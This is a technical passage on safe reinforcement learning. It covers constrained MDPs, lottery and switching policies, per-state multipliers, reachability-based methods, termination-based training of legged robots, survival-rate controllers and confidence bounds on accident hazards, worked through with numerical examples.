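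$$p_t=\frac{0.8\times0.9^t}{0.8\times0.9^t+0.2}.$$

A Markov policy makes a new random choice at each step, taking the risky action with probability $p_t$. The average hazard is then $0.02\,p_t$, and the tail risk is $0.2\,p_t$.

| Step | Chance of the risky action | Average hazard | Tail risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.016 | 0.160 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.012 | 0.116 |
| 30 | 0.14 | 0.003 | 0.029 |

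The risky action has a hazard of 0.02 at every step. The average hazard falls because the policy takes the action less and less often.

A simple deadline does almost as well. If the agent takes the risky action for the first 15 steps and then waits forever, its accident probability is $0.2\,(1-0.9^{15})\approx0.159$ and it reaches the target with probability 0.635. This policy is deterministic, so in this example the improvement comes mainly from being able to stop.

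### From a linear program to a policy

In larger problems, Omidi and colleagues find the best policy with a linear program, which maximises a sum subject to linear constraints. They assume that the agent can never leave the target set $G$ or the unsafe set $\mathcal{U}$ once it enters, so the long-run share of time it spends in each set, averaged over runs, equals its probability of reaching that set.

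The program has two non-negative variables for each state and action. The first, $z(s,a)$, is the long-run share of steps on which the agent is in $s$ and takes $a$. The second, $y(s,a)$, describes how runs pass through states before they settle. Let $\alpha(s)$ be the probability of starting in $s$ and $\epsilon$ the accident limit. The program maximises $\sum_{s\in G,\,a}z(s,a)$ subject to

$$\sum_a z(s',a)=\sum_{s,a}p(s'\mid s,a)\,z(s,a)\quad\text{for every }s',$$

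$$\sum_a z(s',a)+\sum_a y(s',a)-\sum_{s,a}p(s'\mid s,a)\,y(s,a)=\alpha(s')\quad\text{for every }s',$$

$$\sum_{s\in\mathcal{U},\,a}z(s,a)\le\epsilon.$$

The first constraint balances the long-run flow into and out of each state. The second connects the states where runs settle to the states where they start, and the third is the accident limit.

In the three-state example, the solution puts a weight of 0.64 on the target, 0.16 on the accident state and 0.2 on waiting at the start. For the risky action, $y$ is 8, the average number of risky actions per run. This matches the lottery, in which 80% of runs take an average of ten risky actions each.

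One way to turn these numbers into a policy is to choose actions in proportion to $z$ wherever $z$ is positive, and in proportion to $y$ elsewhere. In the example, this policy always waits, because waiting is the only action at the start with a positive $z$. Giving $y$ priority instead produces a policy that always takes the risky action and breaks the limit.

The solution is to begin with the second policy and switch permanently to the first at a random time. Omidi and colleagues take this construction from work by Krass and Vrieze in 2002. Before each step in state $s$, the agent switches with probability

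$$\frac{z(s)}{z(s)+y(s)},$$

where $z(s)$ and $y(s)$ are totals over the actions. In the example this is $0.2/8.2=1/41$. At each step, the agent gives up with probability 1/41 and leaves the start with probability $\tfrac{40}{41}\times0.1=4/41$. It therefore leaves before giving up in four runs out of five, which again gives 0.64 for the target and 0.16 for an accident. Omidi and colleagues call this a lottery policy too, although it spreads the draw over the whole run.

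The switching policy provably achieves the program's optimum whenever the program has a solution. In a six-state example with a required safety probability of 0.85, the first phase alone would reach the target with probability 0.59 but stay safe with probability only 0.81. The second phase alone would stay safe with probability 0.96 but reach the target with probability only 0.38. Switching between them reaches the target with probability 0.54 and stays safe with probability exactly 0.85.

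### Why the earlier stationary method falls short

Ávila and Junca derived the same linear program earlier, in *On reachability of Markov chains* (2018). In their version, a run can continue after entering the unsafe set, so they add one bit to the state to record whether the run has entered it.

A five-state example shows why the bit helps. State 4 is the target, states 1 and 2 are unsafe, and at most half of all runs may enter an unsafe state. A run that starts in state 1 moves to state 3, where the route certain to reach the target goes through state 2. The run can take this route without adding to the risk because it already counts as unsafe. Of the runs that start in state 3, at most half may take it. The bit lets a policy treat these two kinds of run differently. The step number would also work, because runs from state 1 reach state 3 one step later than runs that start there.

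The bit also has a side effect. When Ávila and Junca simulated an object blown across a grid by the wind, the object steered around obstacles until it hit one, then stopped avoiding them. The constraint limits only the chance of a first collision, so a designer who cares about later ones has to add a separate limit.

According to their theorem, the linear program also yields an optimal stationary policy on this augmented state, through the recipe that prioritises $z$. The three-state example contradicts this. While the agent is at the start, the bit is 0 and adds no information, so the recipe still makes the agent wait forever.

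The proof handles the accident limit by subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the score for each accident. At $\lambda=4$, always acting scores $0.8-4\times0.2=0$, and always waiting also scores 0. This penalty and the program's optimum of 0.64 are both correct, but reaching 0.64 within the limit requires a policy that combines acting and waiting in a way no stationary policy can. The method is sound when there is no limit, and Omidi and colleagues show that it also works when the limit does not restrict the best policy.

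Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues (2011) had already corrected a similar mistake in *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives*. An earlier paper had claimed that when an agent pursues several long-run averages at once, policies without memory can come arbitrarily close to the best trade-offs. Brázdil and colleagues gave a counterexample in which even approximating these trade-offs requires both memory and randomisation, and proved that finite memory is always enough.

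### A ship in a windy river

Omidi and colleagues simulated a version of Zermelo's navigation problem to see how much this matters in a larger task. A ship has to reach a port while random winds push it towards an island and the riverbanks. Hitting the island or a bank ends the voyage. The ship can also anchor in a patch of shallow water and stay there safely.

They compared the switching policy with the stationary policy built from the same solution of the linear program, at twelve levels of required safety. Six of them are:

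| Required safety | Switching policy: reaches port | Stationary policy: reaches port | Stationary policy: safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6500 | 0.6691 | 0.6691 | 0.6691 |
| 0.6692 | 0.6690 | 0.6204 | 0.7122 |
| 0.7614 | 0.5553 | 0.5115 | 0.7898 |
| 0.8750 | 0.3402 | 0.3402 | 0.8750 |
| 0.9322 | 0.1600 | 0.1380 | 0.9375 |
| 0.9500 | 0.0829 | 0.0829 | 0.9500 |

Where the two policies differ, the switching policy reaches port 0.27% to 15.96% more often in relative terms. The 15.96% gain, at a required safety of 0.9322, is 2.2 percentage points. The largest absolute gain in the table is 4.9 percentage points, at a required safety of 0.6692.

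The second row shows why the stationary recipe performs worse. The best unrestricted policy is safe with probability 0.6691, so meeting a requirement of 0.6692 needs very little anchoring. But if the program's solution anchors at some grid point in even a few runs, the recipe's policy anchors there every time. The ship is then much safer than necessary and reaches port less often.

The switching policy controls its risk by anchoring. At a required safety of 0.95, it anchors permanently in 86.7% of runs, reaches port in 8.3% and has an accident in 5%. At 0.85, it anchors permanently in 44.9%, reaches port in 40.1% and has an accident in 15%.

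The experiment does not measure the gap between time-dependent policies and the best stationary policy, because the recipe may not produce the best stationary policy. A stationary policy cannot stay anchored at a point with probability one half, since it would randomise again at the next step. But it can always anchor at some grid points and never at others, and with many grid points a careful choice might come close to the optimum. The safety guarantee applies only to a grid model, whose transition probabilities Omidi and colleagues estimated from 100 simulated disturbances per state and action.

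### Who bears the risk of a lottery?

In the three-state lottery, 80% of runs have an accident probability of 0.2, above the limit of 0.16, and the other 20% have no accident risk. A passenger on one of the riskier runs could object that the limit doesn't protect them.

The constraint limits the accident probability calculated before the coin toss, which is an average over all runs. As with the icy ledge, that average suits an operator with many runs better than someone exposed to a single one. Brázdil and colleagues treat the average over runs and the share of runs that do well enough as separate objectives.

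*Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský, 2015) combines the two views by maximising the average while guaranteeing that enough individual runs do well. This helps with costs that build up during a run, but it does not resolve the passenger's objection. A run either has an accident or does not, so the share of safe runs equals the average safety, and the lottery already satisfies a limit on that average.

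It is better to change when the agent tosses the coin. Under the Markov policy, the tail risk of an agent still at the start is 0.16 at step 0 and falls from then on. Under the switching policy, an agent that has not given up faces a tail risk of exactly 0.16 before each draw. Both policies reach the target with probability 0.64, as the original lottery does, but they also keep the agent's tail risk within the limit at the start of every step. They would therefore satisfy an undiscounted version of the requirement in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, which must hold after every reachable history, while the lottery with one early toss would not.

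This works because the agent can stop safely at any time. On the icy ledge, even the safest way off carries a risk of 0.2, so no timing of coin tosses would bring the tail risk down to 0.16.

### What does the state have to record?

Whether a policy is stationary depends on what the state includes. The Markov policy above becomes stationary if the state includes the step number. The switching policy becomes stationary if the state records whether the agent has switched, and a policy that tracks a risk budget becomes stationary if the state includes the budget. Adding information to the state may also remove the need for history without making the policy stationary. In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, the augmented state makes a Markov policy sufficient over a fixed number of steps, but that policy may still depend on the step number.

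Sometimes a policy does not have to change over time if the state includes a record of past events. Xuan and Wang (2026), in *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies*, study tasks in which the agent should complete a goal and must also meet a second requirement with at least a given probability, such as a drone returning to base for inspection. In part of their example, one action reaches the required place with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Another action completes the goal but makes it impossible to go back. The agent should repeat the first action until it succeeds and then take the second. A Markov policy cannot do this reliably, because the number of attempts is random and the agent cannot tell from the step number whether one has succeeded. Xuan and Wang prove that a stationary policy is optimal when the state records whether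 an attempt has succeeded.

The accident limit in the three-state example does not work this way, and the reason lies in their proof. It replaces a policy that depends on history with a stationary one that uses each action in proportion to how often the old policy took it:

$$\pi(a\mid x)=\frac{\mu(x,a)}{\mu(x)},$$

where $\mu(x,a)$ is the expected number of times the old policy takes action $a$ in state $x$ before it meets either requirement, and $\mu(x)$ is the total over the actions. This needs finite counts. Xuan and Wang can ensure that, because an agent that waits forever satisfies neither requirement and loses nothing by trying. Under an accident limit, waiting forever keeps the agent safe. The lottery takes an average of eight risky actions and infinitely many waits, so the formula would give the risky action a probability of zero.

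Discounting makes the counts finite, and in ordinary discounted CMDPs a stationary policy is sufficient. If the three-state task ended with probability 0.01 after each step, a stationary policy could take the risky action with probability 0.38, have an accident with probability 0.16 and reach the target with probability 0.64. In a run of exactly 100 steps, it could match those accident and success rates by taking the risky action with probability a little under one sixth. The extreme gap is therefore specific to tasks without an end. The stationary policy is still slower in the discounted task, where its successful runs take 21 steps on average, compared with 9 for an agent that always takes the risky action.

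Geibel and Wysotzki's warning that discounting understates risk still applies when a task has no end. Omidi and colleagues tested a discounted method for finding the states from which a simulated pendulum can stay within its limits forever. The method also included states from which every policy has some chance of eventually leaving the limits, and it included more of them at the heaviest discount.

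Even with discounting, the best policy may not be stationary if the cost limit must hold after every history. In an example from *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, the agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability and then moves to state 3, where it can earn a reward of 1 at a cost of 1. The limit on future cost is 0 in state 1 and 1 in the other two. A stationary policy must always refuse the reward, since any chance of accepting it would break the limit in state 1. A policy that depends on the starting state can accept the reward in the half of runs that start in state 2. Knowing the step number does not help, because every run reaches state 3 at the same step.

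The paper also proves that finding even a nearly optimal stationary policy under such limits is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. The problem becomes easier if the policy can depend on history. The agent keeps track of two numbers, the expected reward and the expected cost it still has to deliver, and updates them after each step. If small violations of the limits are acceptable, an algorithm can compute a nearly optimal policy of this kind in polynomial time.

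Some learning methods use a policy that depends only on the current state anyway. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, minimise cost while requiring the agent to reach its target safely with probability at least $p$ from every state where this is possible. If the requirement applies at every step, it rules out a lottery in the three-state example, because an agent that had given up would still be at the start with no chance of success. Their algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy for a substitute objective, but this result does not show how that policy compares with the best history-dependent policy.

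## How can varying hazard enter what the learner optimises?

A shield keeps an agent safe by blocking or replacing its actions. A designer can instead change the objective so that risky actions score worse during learning. Geibel and Wysotzki used a single weight to trade off reward against risk, and Ono and colleagues applied the same penalty to every unsafe step. But using one weight or penalty for the whole task can leave some states badly protected.

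### A price for each state

A Lagrange multiplier is a price that the learner adjusts as it goes. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected reward of a policy, $C(\pi)$ its expected cost and $d$ the limit on that cost, the learner looks for a policy that maximises

$$J(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(C(\pi)-d\bigr),\qquad \lambda\ge0.$$

It raises $\lambda$ while the cost is above $d$ and lowers it while the cost is below.

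Suppose the robot starts half its runs beside the ten-square ledge and half in a corridor with no hazard. The accident probability may not exceed 0.05. If the robot always crosses, its risk is 0.096 in the ledge runs and zero in the corridor runs, which averages 0.048. This average meets the limit, so $\lambda$ falls to zero and the robot is not penalised for crossing, even though the risk in the ledge runs is nearly twice the limit.

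Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, apply the limit to each starting state separately, provided that some policy can meet it there. Each state $s$ then has its own multiplier $\lambda(s)$, and the learner maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_s\bigl[V^\pi(s)-\lambda(s)\,\bigl(V_C^\pi(s)-d\bigr)\bigr],$$

where $V^\pi(s)$ and $V_C^\pi(s)$ are the expected future reward and cost from $s$. Wisniewski and Bujorianu also gave each state its own multiplier, but a table of them is impossible when there are infinitely many states. Ma and colleagues train a neural network to output $\lambda(s)$ instead. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for autonomous driving, passes the network's output through the Softplus function, which keeps the multiplier positive.

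In the example, $\lambda(s)$ stays near zero in the corridor and rises beside the ledge. If crossing earns an expected reward of 1, it stops being worthwhile at a multiplier of about 10.5, since $10.5\times0.096\approx1$. The best policy switches from always crossing to never crossing as the multiplier passes that value. The limit of 0.05 would allow crossing in 52% of runs, so a learner can oscillate around that rate. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method still oscillates this way. To reduce the oscillations, they update the multiplier network less often than the other networks and start training it only once the estimated cost is close to the limit.

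*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the usual remedies for oscillation suit a single multiplier but are inadequate for a network that outputs a multiplier for each state. It trains the network by supervised regression towards a target value for each state, and reports steadier training and better safety and reward than earlier methods.

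The size of the multiplier $\lambda(s)$ also indicates whether the limit can be met in a given state. At the optimum, $\lambda(s)$ is zero where the limit does not bind and positive where it does. Where no policy can meet the limit, it grows without bound. For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second with a maximum deceleration of 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop, so at 8 metres from an obstacle no policy can prevent a crash. The growing multiplier makes the learner ignore reward there and choose the action with the lowest cost. During training, a growing multiplier is harder to interpret, because $\lambda(s)$ also grows where a safe policy exists but the learner has not found it yet.

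Ma and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks with obstacles, and allowed at most 10% of actions to be unsafe. The comparison methods apply the same limit on average. TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian each use a single multiplier.

| Task | Method | Return | Unsafe actions | Episodes over the limit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Button | Feasible Actor-Critic | 17.1 | 6.4% | 3 |
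| | TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.8 | 10.5% | 52 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 20.5 | 11.1% | 66 |
| | CPO | 25.7 | 13.2% | 73 |
| Car-Goal | Feasible Actor-Critic | 7.5 | 6.1% | 8 |
| | TRPO-Lagrangian | 12.5 | 12.3% | 69 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 11.0 | 9.8% | 47 |
| | CPO | 18.6 | 16.7% | 77 |

The weakness of an average limit is clearest in PPO-Lagrangian's results on Car-Goal, where it met the limit on average but exceeded it in 47 of 100 episodes. The comparison is less informative about the value of separate multipliers, because Feasible Actor-Critic was also much safer on average. A single multiplier with a limit of 6% might also have produced few bad episodes.

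Another theorem in the paper states that, under convexity assumptions, the best reward under the separate limits is at least as high as under the average limit. This cannot be true in general. When every starting state can meet the limit, any policy that satisfies the separate limits also satisfies the average one, as the paper proves elsewhere. The average limit therefore allows at least as many policies, so its best reward cannot be lower. In the ledge example, the best reward is strictly higher under the average limit, because the robot can cross every time. The proof relies on a lemma that minimising a jointly convex function over one of its variables gives a concave function, but the result is convex. Feasible Actor-Critic earned the highest return in three simulated walking tasks with a speed limit, but that advantage must come from better learning.

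### The worst violation ahead

A total cost does not separate one serious violation from many small ones. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, limit the worst violation still to come. Their method, RCRL, uses a function $h(s)$ that is positive when a state violates the constraint and measures by how much. (This $h$ is a size, not a hazard probability.) The safety value of a state is

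$$V_h^\pi(s)=\max_{t\ge0}h(s_t)=\max\bigl\{h(s),\,V_h^\pi(s')\bigr\},$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The second form lets the learner estimate the value step by step, much as it estimates future reward.

For the same car, let $h$ be its distance past a stop line. At 8 metres before the line, $h=-8$ and the car is safe for the moment, but even with full braking it will overrun by 2 metres, so its best possible safety value is 2. At 12 metres before the line, the best value is −2 and the car can still stop in time. The states whose best value is at most zero form the largest feasible set, from which some policy can stay safe forever.

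RCRL requires $V_h^\pi(s)\le0$ in every feasible starting state, again with a multiplier for each state. Yu and colleagues cap the multipliers at a large value because those in infeasible states would otherwise grow without limit. The agent then pursues reward where safety is achievable and mainly reduces the worst violation elsewhere.

In a test on an object with limited acceleration, the feasible set that RCRL learned closely matched a numerical solution. In another, a simulated quadrotor had to follow a circle that extended beyond its permitted range of heights. RCRL followed the circle closely within the range and ended with no violations. A method based on a control barrier function, which limits how fast the system may approach the boundary, also ended with none, but its quadrotor only flew back and forth horizontally. To learn the feasible set accurately, RCRL explores up to its edge,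 which causes more violations early in learning.

The method assumes that each action has only one possible outcome, so it would not account for how likely a fall is on a slippery ledge. The definitions of Hans and colleagues do not account for this likelihood either.

### The chance of a violation

Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, bring the likelihood back. Their method, RESPO, learns $p(s)$, an estimate of the chance that even the safest policy will have a violation from $s$ onwards. This is tail risk under the safest policy. The learner then minimises

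$$\bigl(1-p(s)\bigr)\bigl[-V^\pi(s)+\lambda V_c^\pi(s)\bigr]+p(s)\,V_c^\pi(s),$$

where $V_c^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted total of future violations.

There is only one multiplier here, but the price of a violation still varies by state. Reward has a weight of $1-p$ and cost a weight of $\lambda(1-p)+p$, so the price of cost in units of reward is

$$\lambda+\frac{p(s)}{1-p(s)}.$$

Where the safest policy has no risk, the penalty weight is $\lambda$. It rises to $\lambda+1$ where $p=0.5$ and $\lambda+9$ where $p=0.9$, and it grows without limit as an accident becomes unavoidable. The multiplier network in Feasible Actor-Critic has to learn this pattern from violations, whereas RESPO computes it from an estimated probability.

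Ganai and colleagues measure the total violation instead of the worst one because the worst one is a poor measure of recovery. If a car has overrun a line by 2 metres, its worst violation from then on is at least 2 metres whether it reverses at once or stays there forever. The total is much smaller if it reverses. They prove that in a deterministic environment, with a discount factor close enough to 1, the best policy returns to the feasible set whenever it can.

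RESPO has a weakness where every action carries some risk. It constrains the expected future violation to be zero, and each update changes $\lambda$ in proportion to $(1-p)$ times the estimated future cost. Neither factor is negative, so $\lambda$ can never fall. On the sloping margin around the pit, where even pausing has a hazard of 0.001, $\lambda$ would climb until it reached the designer's cap. A designer who would accept a 5% chance of an accident cannot specify that in the constraint.

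The experiments cover six simulated tasks. RESPO generally earned the most reward among the safe methods with few or no violations, and it had none in HalfCheetah, a running task. In PointButton, RCRL earned slightly more reward but had over three times as many violations. Feasible Actor-Critic tended to be cautious and earn little, but Ganai and colleagues had set its cost limit to zero, so the result is little evidence of how it would perform with the 10% allowance its designers used.

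Ablations of RESPO, which change one part of the method at a time, support two design choices. Replacing the total of future violations with RCRL's worst violation led to very high costs. Learning $p(s)$ either faster or slower reduced reward. If $p(s)$ changes too quickly, it tracks the risk of the current, partly trained policy instead of the risk of the safest one. If it changes too slowly, $\lambda$ may have become very large by the time the estimate is useful.

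### Ending the run at random

A learner can become cautious without any explicit penalty if accidents simply cut off its future reward. Let $h(s)$ now be the hazard in state $s$ under the current policy, and suppose an accident ends the run. The agent receives the reward at step $t$ only if it has survived all the earlier steps. With an ordinary discount factor $\gamma$, its expected return is therefore

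$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\ge0}\left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\gamma\,\bigl(1-h(s_i)\bigr)\right)r(s_t)\right],$$

where the average runs over the states the agent would visit if it kept surviving. Each visit to a state multiplies everything that follows by $\gamma(1-h(s))$. Random termination thus has the same effect as a discount factor that depends on the state. With $\gamma=0.99$, the factor is 0.99 on flat floor and about 0.98 on the ledge.

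The one-step form shows what price this puts on risk:

$$V(s)=r(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]-h(s)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

The last term is a penalty equal to the hazard multiplied by the value of surviving. For a hazard of 0.01, the penalty is about 1 when the agent can expect another 100 units of reward, but only 0.01 when it can expect one more unit. The agent therefore becomes more willing to take risks as its expected remaining reward falls. This is sensible if an accident does no harm except to end the task, but it is a poor rule if an accident destroys a robot that costs the same to replace at every step.

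The method sets no limit on risk either. Suppose the far side of the ledge is worth 100 and there is no discounting. Crossing carries a risk of 0.096, so it is worth about 90.4. The robot therefore takes a safe detour worth 95 but crosses if the detour is worth 85, even if the designer considers that risk too high. If the rewards are negative, the robot does best to jump into the pit at once, because that ends the run.

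### A walking robot and its artificial hazards

*CaT* ("Constraints as Terminations"; Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) turns this mechanism into a training method for legged robots. When the simulated robot breaks a constraint, the learning algorithm applies an artificial hazard, scaling down current and future rewards as if the run had ended with probability $\delta$. The simulation carries on, so the robot can learn how to recover.

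The termination probability grows with the size of the violation:

$$\delta=\max_i\ p_i^{\max}\,\min\!\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\,1\right).$$

Here $c_i^+$ is the amount by which the robot exceeds constraint $i$, $c_i^{\max}$ is a moving average of the largest recent violations of that constraint, and $p_i^{\max}$ is the highest termination probability that violating it can produce. Suppose the limit on a joint's torque is 3 newton-metres, $c_i^{\max}$ is 2 newton-metres, and $p_i^{\max}$ is 0.25. A torque of 4 newton-metres exceeds the limit by 1, so $\delta=0.25\times\tfrac12=0.125$, and the robot keeps 87.5% of the reward from that step on. Because the formula takes the maximum over constraints, breaking two at once reduces the reward only as much as breaking the one that gives the larger $\delta$.

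A penalty that grows with the violation proved essential. The robot has more than 60 constraints, and an untrained one always breaks some of them. Chane-Sane and colleagues compared four methods in simulation on flat ground, with four training runs each:

| Method | Reward | Time over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation ends all future reward | 0 | – |
| $p_i^{\max}=1$ for every constraint | 0 | – |
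| N-P3O, a method with explicit penalties | 593.2 | 8% |
| Constraints as Terminations | 682.9 | 0.5% |

They suggest that in the first case the robot lost all its reward from the outset and had nothing to learn from.

Some of the limits also depend on the state. Style constraints, such as keeping the body within 0.1 radians of level, apply only when a terrain scan shows flat ground. Chane-Sane and colleagues tested different versions of the method on a real four-legged robot, Solo-12, with 40 attempts at each of four obstacles. One version rewarded the robot for matching a commanded speed, and another made matching that speed a constraint.

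| Training | Average success | Success on the high platform | Time over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style limits everywhere | 34.4% | 17.5% | 3.7% |
| Style limits on flat ground, speed rewarded | 79.4% | 77.5% | 0.5% |
| Style limits on flat ground, speed constrained | 90.6% | 85.0% | 1.7% |

A robot cannot climb a platform as high as its own body without tilting. Lifting the style limits on rough ground more than doubled the success rate and reduced the time the robot spent above the torque limit, which still applied everywhere. This is good evidence for varying limits by state, although the limits that varied governed the robot's gait, not its safety. The robot also relied on external cameras and a known map of the course to sense the terrain.

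### Limits that change during training

The termination probabilities also vary over training. Chane-Sane and colleagues keep $p_i^{\max}=1$ throughout for collisions of the knees or body and for excessive foot forces, but raise it from 0.05 to 0.25 for the other constraints as training proceeds. The robot acts 50 times a second, so after one second at the maximum violation of one of these other constraints, it retains 7.7% of its future reward at the start of training and less than a millionth at the end. Early in training, the robot loses little enough reward that it can pass through a violation to find a better way of walking, but later the loss is too great.

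The moving average also tightens the constraints, because the largest recent violation shrinks as the policy improves, and the same excess becomes a larger fraction of it. In the torque example, once the largest recent violation has fallen from 2 to 1, an excess of 1 causes termination with probability 0.25 instead of 0.125.

The experiments show that enforcing every constraint at full strictness from the start prevents learning. It remains unclear whether the gradual increase helps, because no version held the softer constraints at a constant 0.25.

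Simmer, the method introduced in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, instead changes the safety budget that each run starts with as training proceeds. This schedule can move in the opposite direction from the one for Solo-12. A robot learning in a real room might start with a budget of 0.01 and receive 0.05 only once it has learned to walk steadily, because its early falls do damage. In a simulator, falls do no damage, so it makes sense to be lenient first and strict later.

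### Survival per step in the long run

Penalties and terminations both mix safety with reward. In *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026) use separate controllers for the task and for safety. The regular controller minimises the task's average cost, and the emergency controller maximises the agent's long-run survival rate.

To define that rate, consider a fixed policy and write down only the transition probabilities among safe states. Each row of the resulting matrix adds up to less than 1 if the state has a hazard, and the missing part is the hazard. Take two safe states, one calm and one dangerous:

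$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.90&0.09\\0.50&0.40\end{pmatrix}.$$

From the calm state, the agent stays with probability 0.90, moves to the dangerous state with probability 0.09 and has an accident with probability 0.01. In the dangerous state the hazard is 0.10.

Multiplying $P$ by itself $n$ times and adding up each row gives the chance of surviving $n$ steps from each state. For large $n$, each further step multiplies this chance by the largest eigenvalue of $P$, written $\Lambda$. For this matrix it solves $\Lambda^2-1.3\Lambda+0.315=0$, so

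$$\Lambda=\frac{1.3+\sqrt{0.43}}{2}\approx0.978.$$

The long-run hazard is therefore about 2.2% per step. It is much closer to 1% than to 10% because, among runs that have survived for a long time, 86.5% are in the calm state and 13.5% are in the dangerous one, which gives an average hazard of $0.865\times0.01+0.135\times0.10\approx0.022$. The starting state changes the long-run chance of survival only by a constant factor. For example, the chance of surviving 100 steps is 10.9% from the calm state and 9.4% from the dangerous one.

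The same number arises from a reward. Lin and colleagues let the emergency controller's reward in each state be the logarithm of one-step survival, $\log(1-h)$, so that adding rewards corresponds to multiplying survival chances. They imagine a process that never leaves the safe states, in which each row of $P$ is scaled up to add to 1. Then

$$\log\Lambda=\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac1n\log\mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\log\bigl(1-h(X_t)\bigr)\right)\right],$$

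where $X_t$ is the state of the imagined process. The exponential cannot be dropped. The plain average of the logarithms in the example corresponds to a survival rate of 0.9768 per step, slightly below the true 0.9779, because it gives too little weight to runs that avoid the dangerous state.

A long-run rate does not reflect a danger that occurs only once. Suppose the robot crosses the ten-square ledge and then stays on flat floor forever. Its chance of surviving $n$ steps settles at 0.904, and since $0.904^{1/n}$ approaches 1, its long-run survival per step is 1, the same as for a robot that never crosses. Lin and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that the agent can get from any safe state to any other under every policy, so any hazard recurs and keeps $\Lambda$ below 1. The rate suits a machine that revisits the same states indefinitely, such as a delivery robot, better than one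 on a single mission.

### How the two controllers learn

The Q-SCC algorithm learns without access to the transition probabilities. The emergency controller updates its values quickly, using a sample of zero whenever a step leads to an unsafe state. It picks the emergency action with the best survival rate against the worst regular action, so its protection does not depend on the regular controller choosing good actions. A switching rule keeps the current emergency action unless another is better by a set margin.

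The regular controller learns more slowly and uses adjusted transition probabilities that favour next states with better long-run survival. In the two-state example, a run in the dangerous state has 0.865 times the long-run survival chance of one in the calm state. Among runs that go on surviving, the chance of moving from calm to dangerous is therefore

$$\frac{0.09\times0.865}{0.978}\approx0.080$$

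instead of 0.09. The adjusted probabilities add up to 1 for every action, which means that the regular controller pays nothing for an action's hazard. If the emergency controller cannot remove the danger, the regular one may choose a risky shortcut because it looks cheap among the runs that survive.

Lin and colleagues prove that the emergency values converge with probability 1 if the agent tries every combination of actions in every safe state infinitely often. If every safe state also has an emergency action that removes all hazard whatever the regular controller does, the limiting policy never leaves the safe states. They say that this guarantee covers neither exploration during training nor a policy that has trained for a finite time. It can hardly cover exploration because the agent must try the dangerous combinations repeatedly while exploring.

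The experiments compared Q-SCC with RCRL and RESPO in two small environments, using 100 random seeds for each method. The first is a grid of 25 squares, with three unsafe squares between the start and the goal. The second simplifies the CarGoal task from Safety Gymnasium to 169 safe states and one unsafe state, with a barrier of hazards between the car and its goal. In both, the emergency controller can choose Normal or Shield, and Shield prevents every move into an unsafe state. On the grid, Shield also lowers the probability that the agent moves in the intended direction from 0.7 to 0.6.

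With exploration switched off, the trained Q-SCC policies had a violation probability of zero in both environments and reached the goal more often than RCRL and RESPO. Those two methods could take the same actions, including Shield, but still had high violation probabilities. RCRL was at a disadvantage on the grid because it was designed for deterministic environments.

A rule that always chooses Shield would also have no violations, so the tests show that Q-SCC can learn to select a perfectly safe action when one exists. They do not test the survival eigenvalue as a way of choosing between hazards, because Shield makes $\Lambda$ equal to 1 and the best emergency action is the one with no hazard on the next step. Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that CarGoal breaks their theorem's assumption, because some of its safe states cannot be reached from others. A harder test would give every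 available action some hazard, as in the two-state matrix, and require the controller to find the policy that survives longest.

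## How does a learner estimate a hazard it does not know?

So far the robot's hazards have mostly been known numbers, such as 0.01 on the ledge and 0.001 on the margin. A real agent usually has to infer them from experience, but it has little data on accidents that should almost never happen.

### Three divided by the number of visits

Suppose the agent takes the same action in the same state $n$ times and never has an accident. If the hazard is $h$ and the visits are independent, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-h)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the hazard is the value at which that chance drops to 5%:

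$$(1-h)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad h=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ accident-free visits to a state, the 95% upper confidence bound on its hazard is about $3/n$, where the 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05\approx2.996$. Spreading a total risk of 0.05 evenly over 100 steps limits the hazard to about 0.0005 per step. The agent therefore needs about 6,000 accident-free visits to show with 95% confidence that a state's hazard is within this limit.

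That covers one action in one state. A room with 100 squares and four actions has 400 such pairs, so covering them all takes 2.4 million visits. Using Boole's inequality to make all 400 bounds hold together with 95% confidence means each one must hold with confidence $1-0.05/400$, which triples the visits to about 18,000 per pair.

Even if the true hazard is 0.0001, a fifth of the limit, the agent has a 45% chance of at least one accident in 6,000 visits. One accident raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, so the agent then needs about 9,500 visits in total to bring the bound down to the limit.

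Testing a whole policy takes far fewer runs than estimating the hazard in each state. If 59 independent runs pass without an accident, the learner can conclude with 95% confidence that the policy's accident probability is below 0.05 per run. This bound holds only for the policy that produced those runs and the starting states it faced, so the learner needs a new set of runs whenever learning changes the policy.

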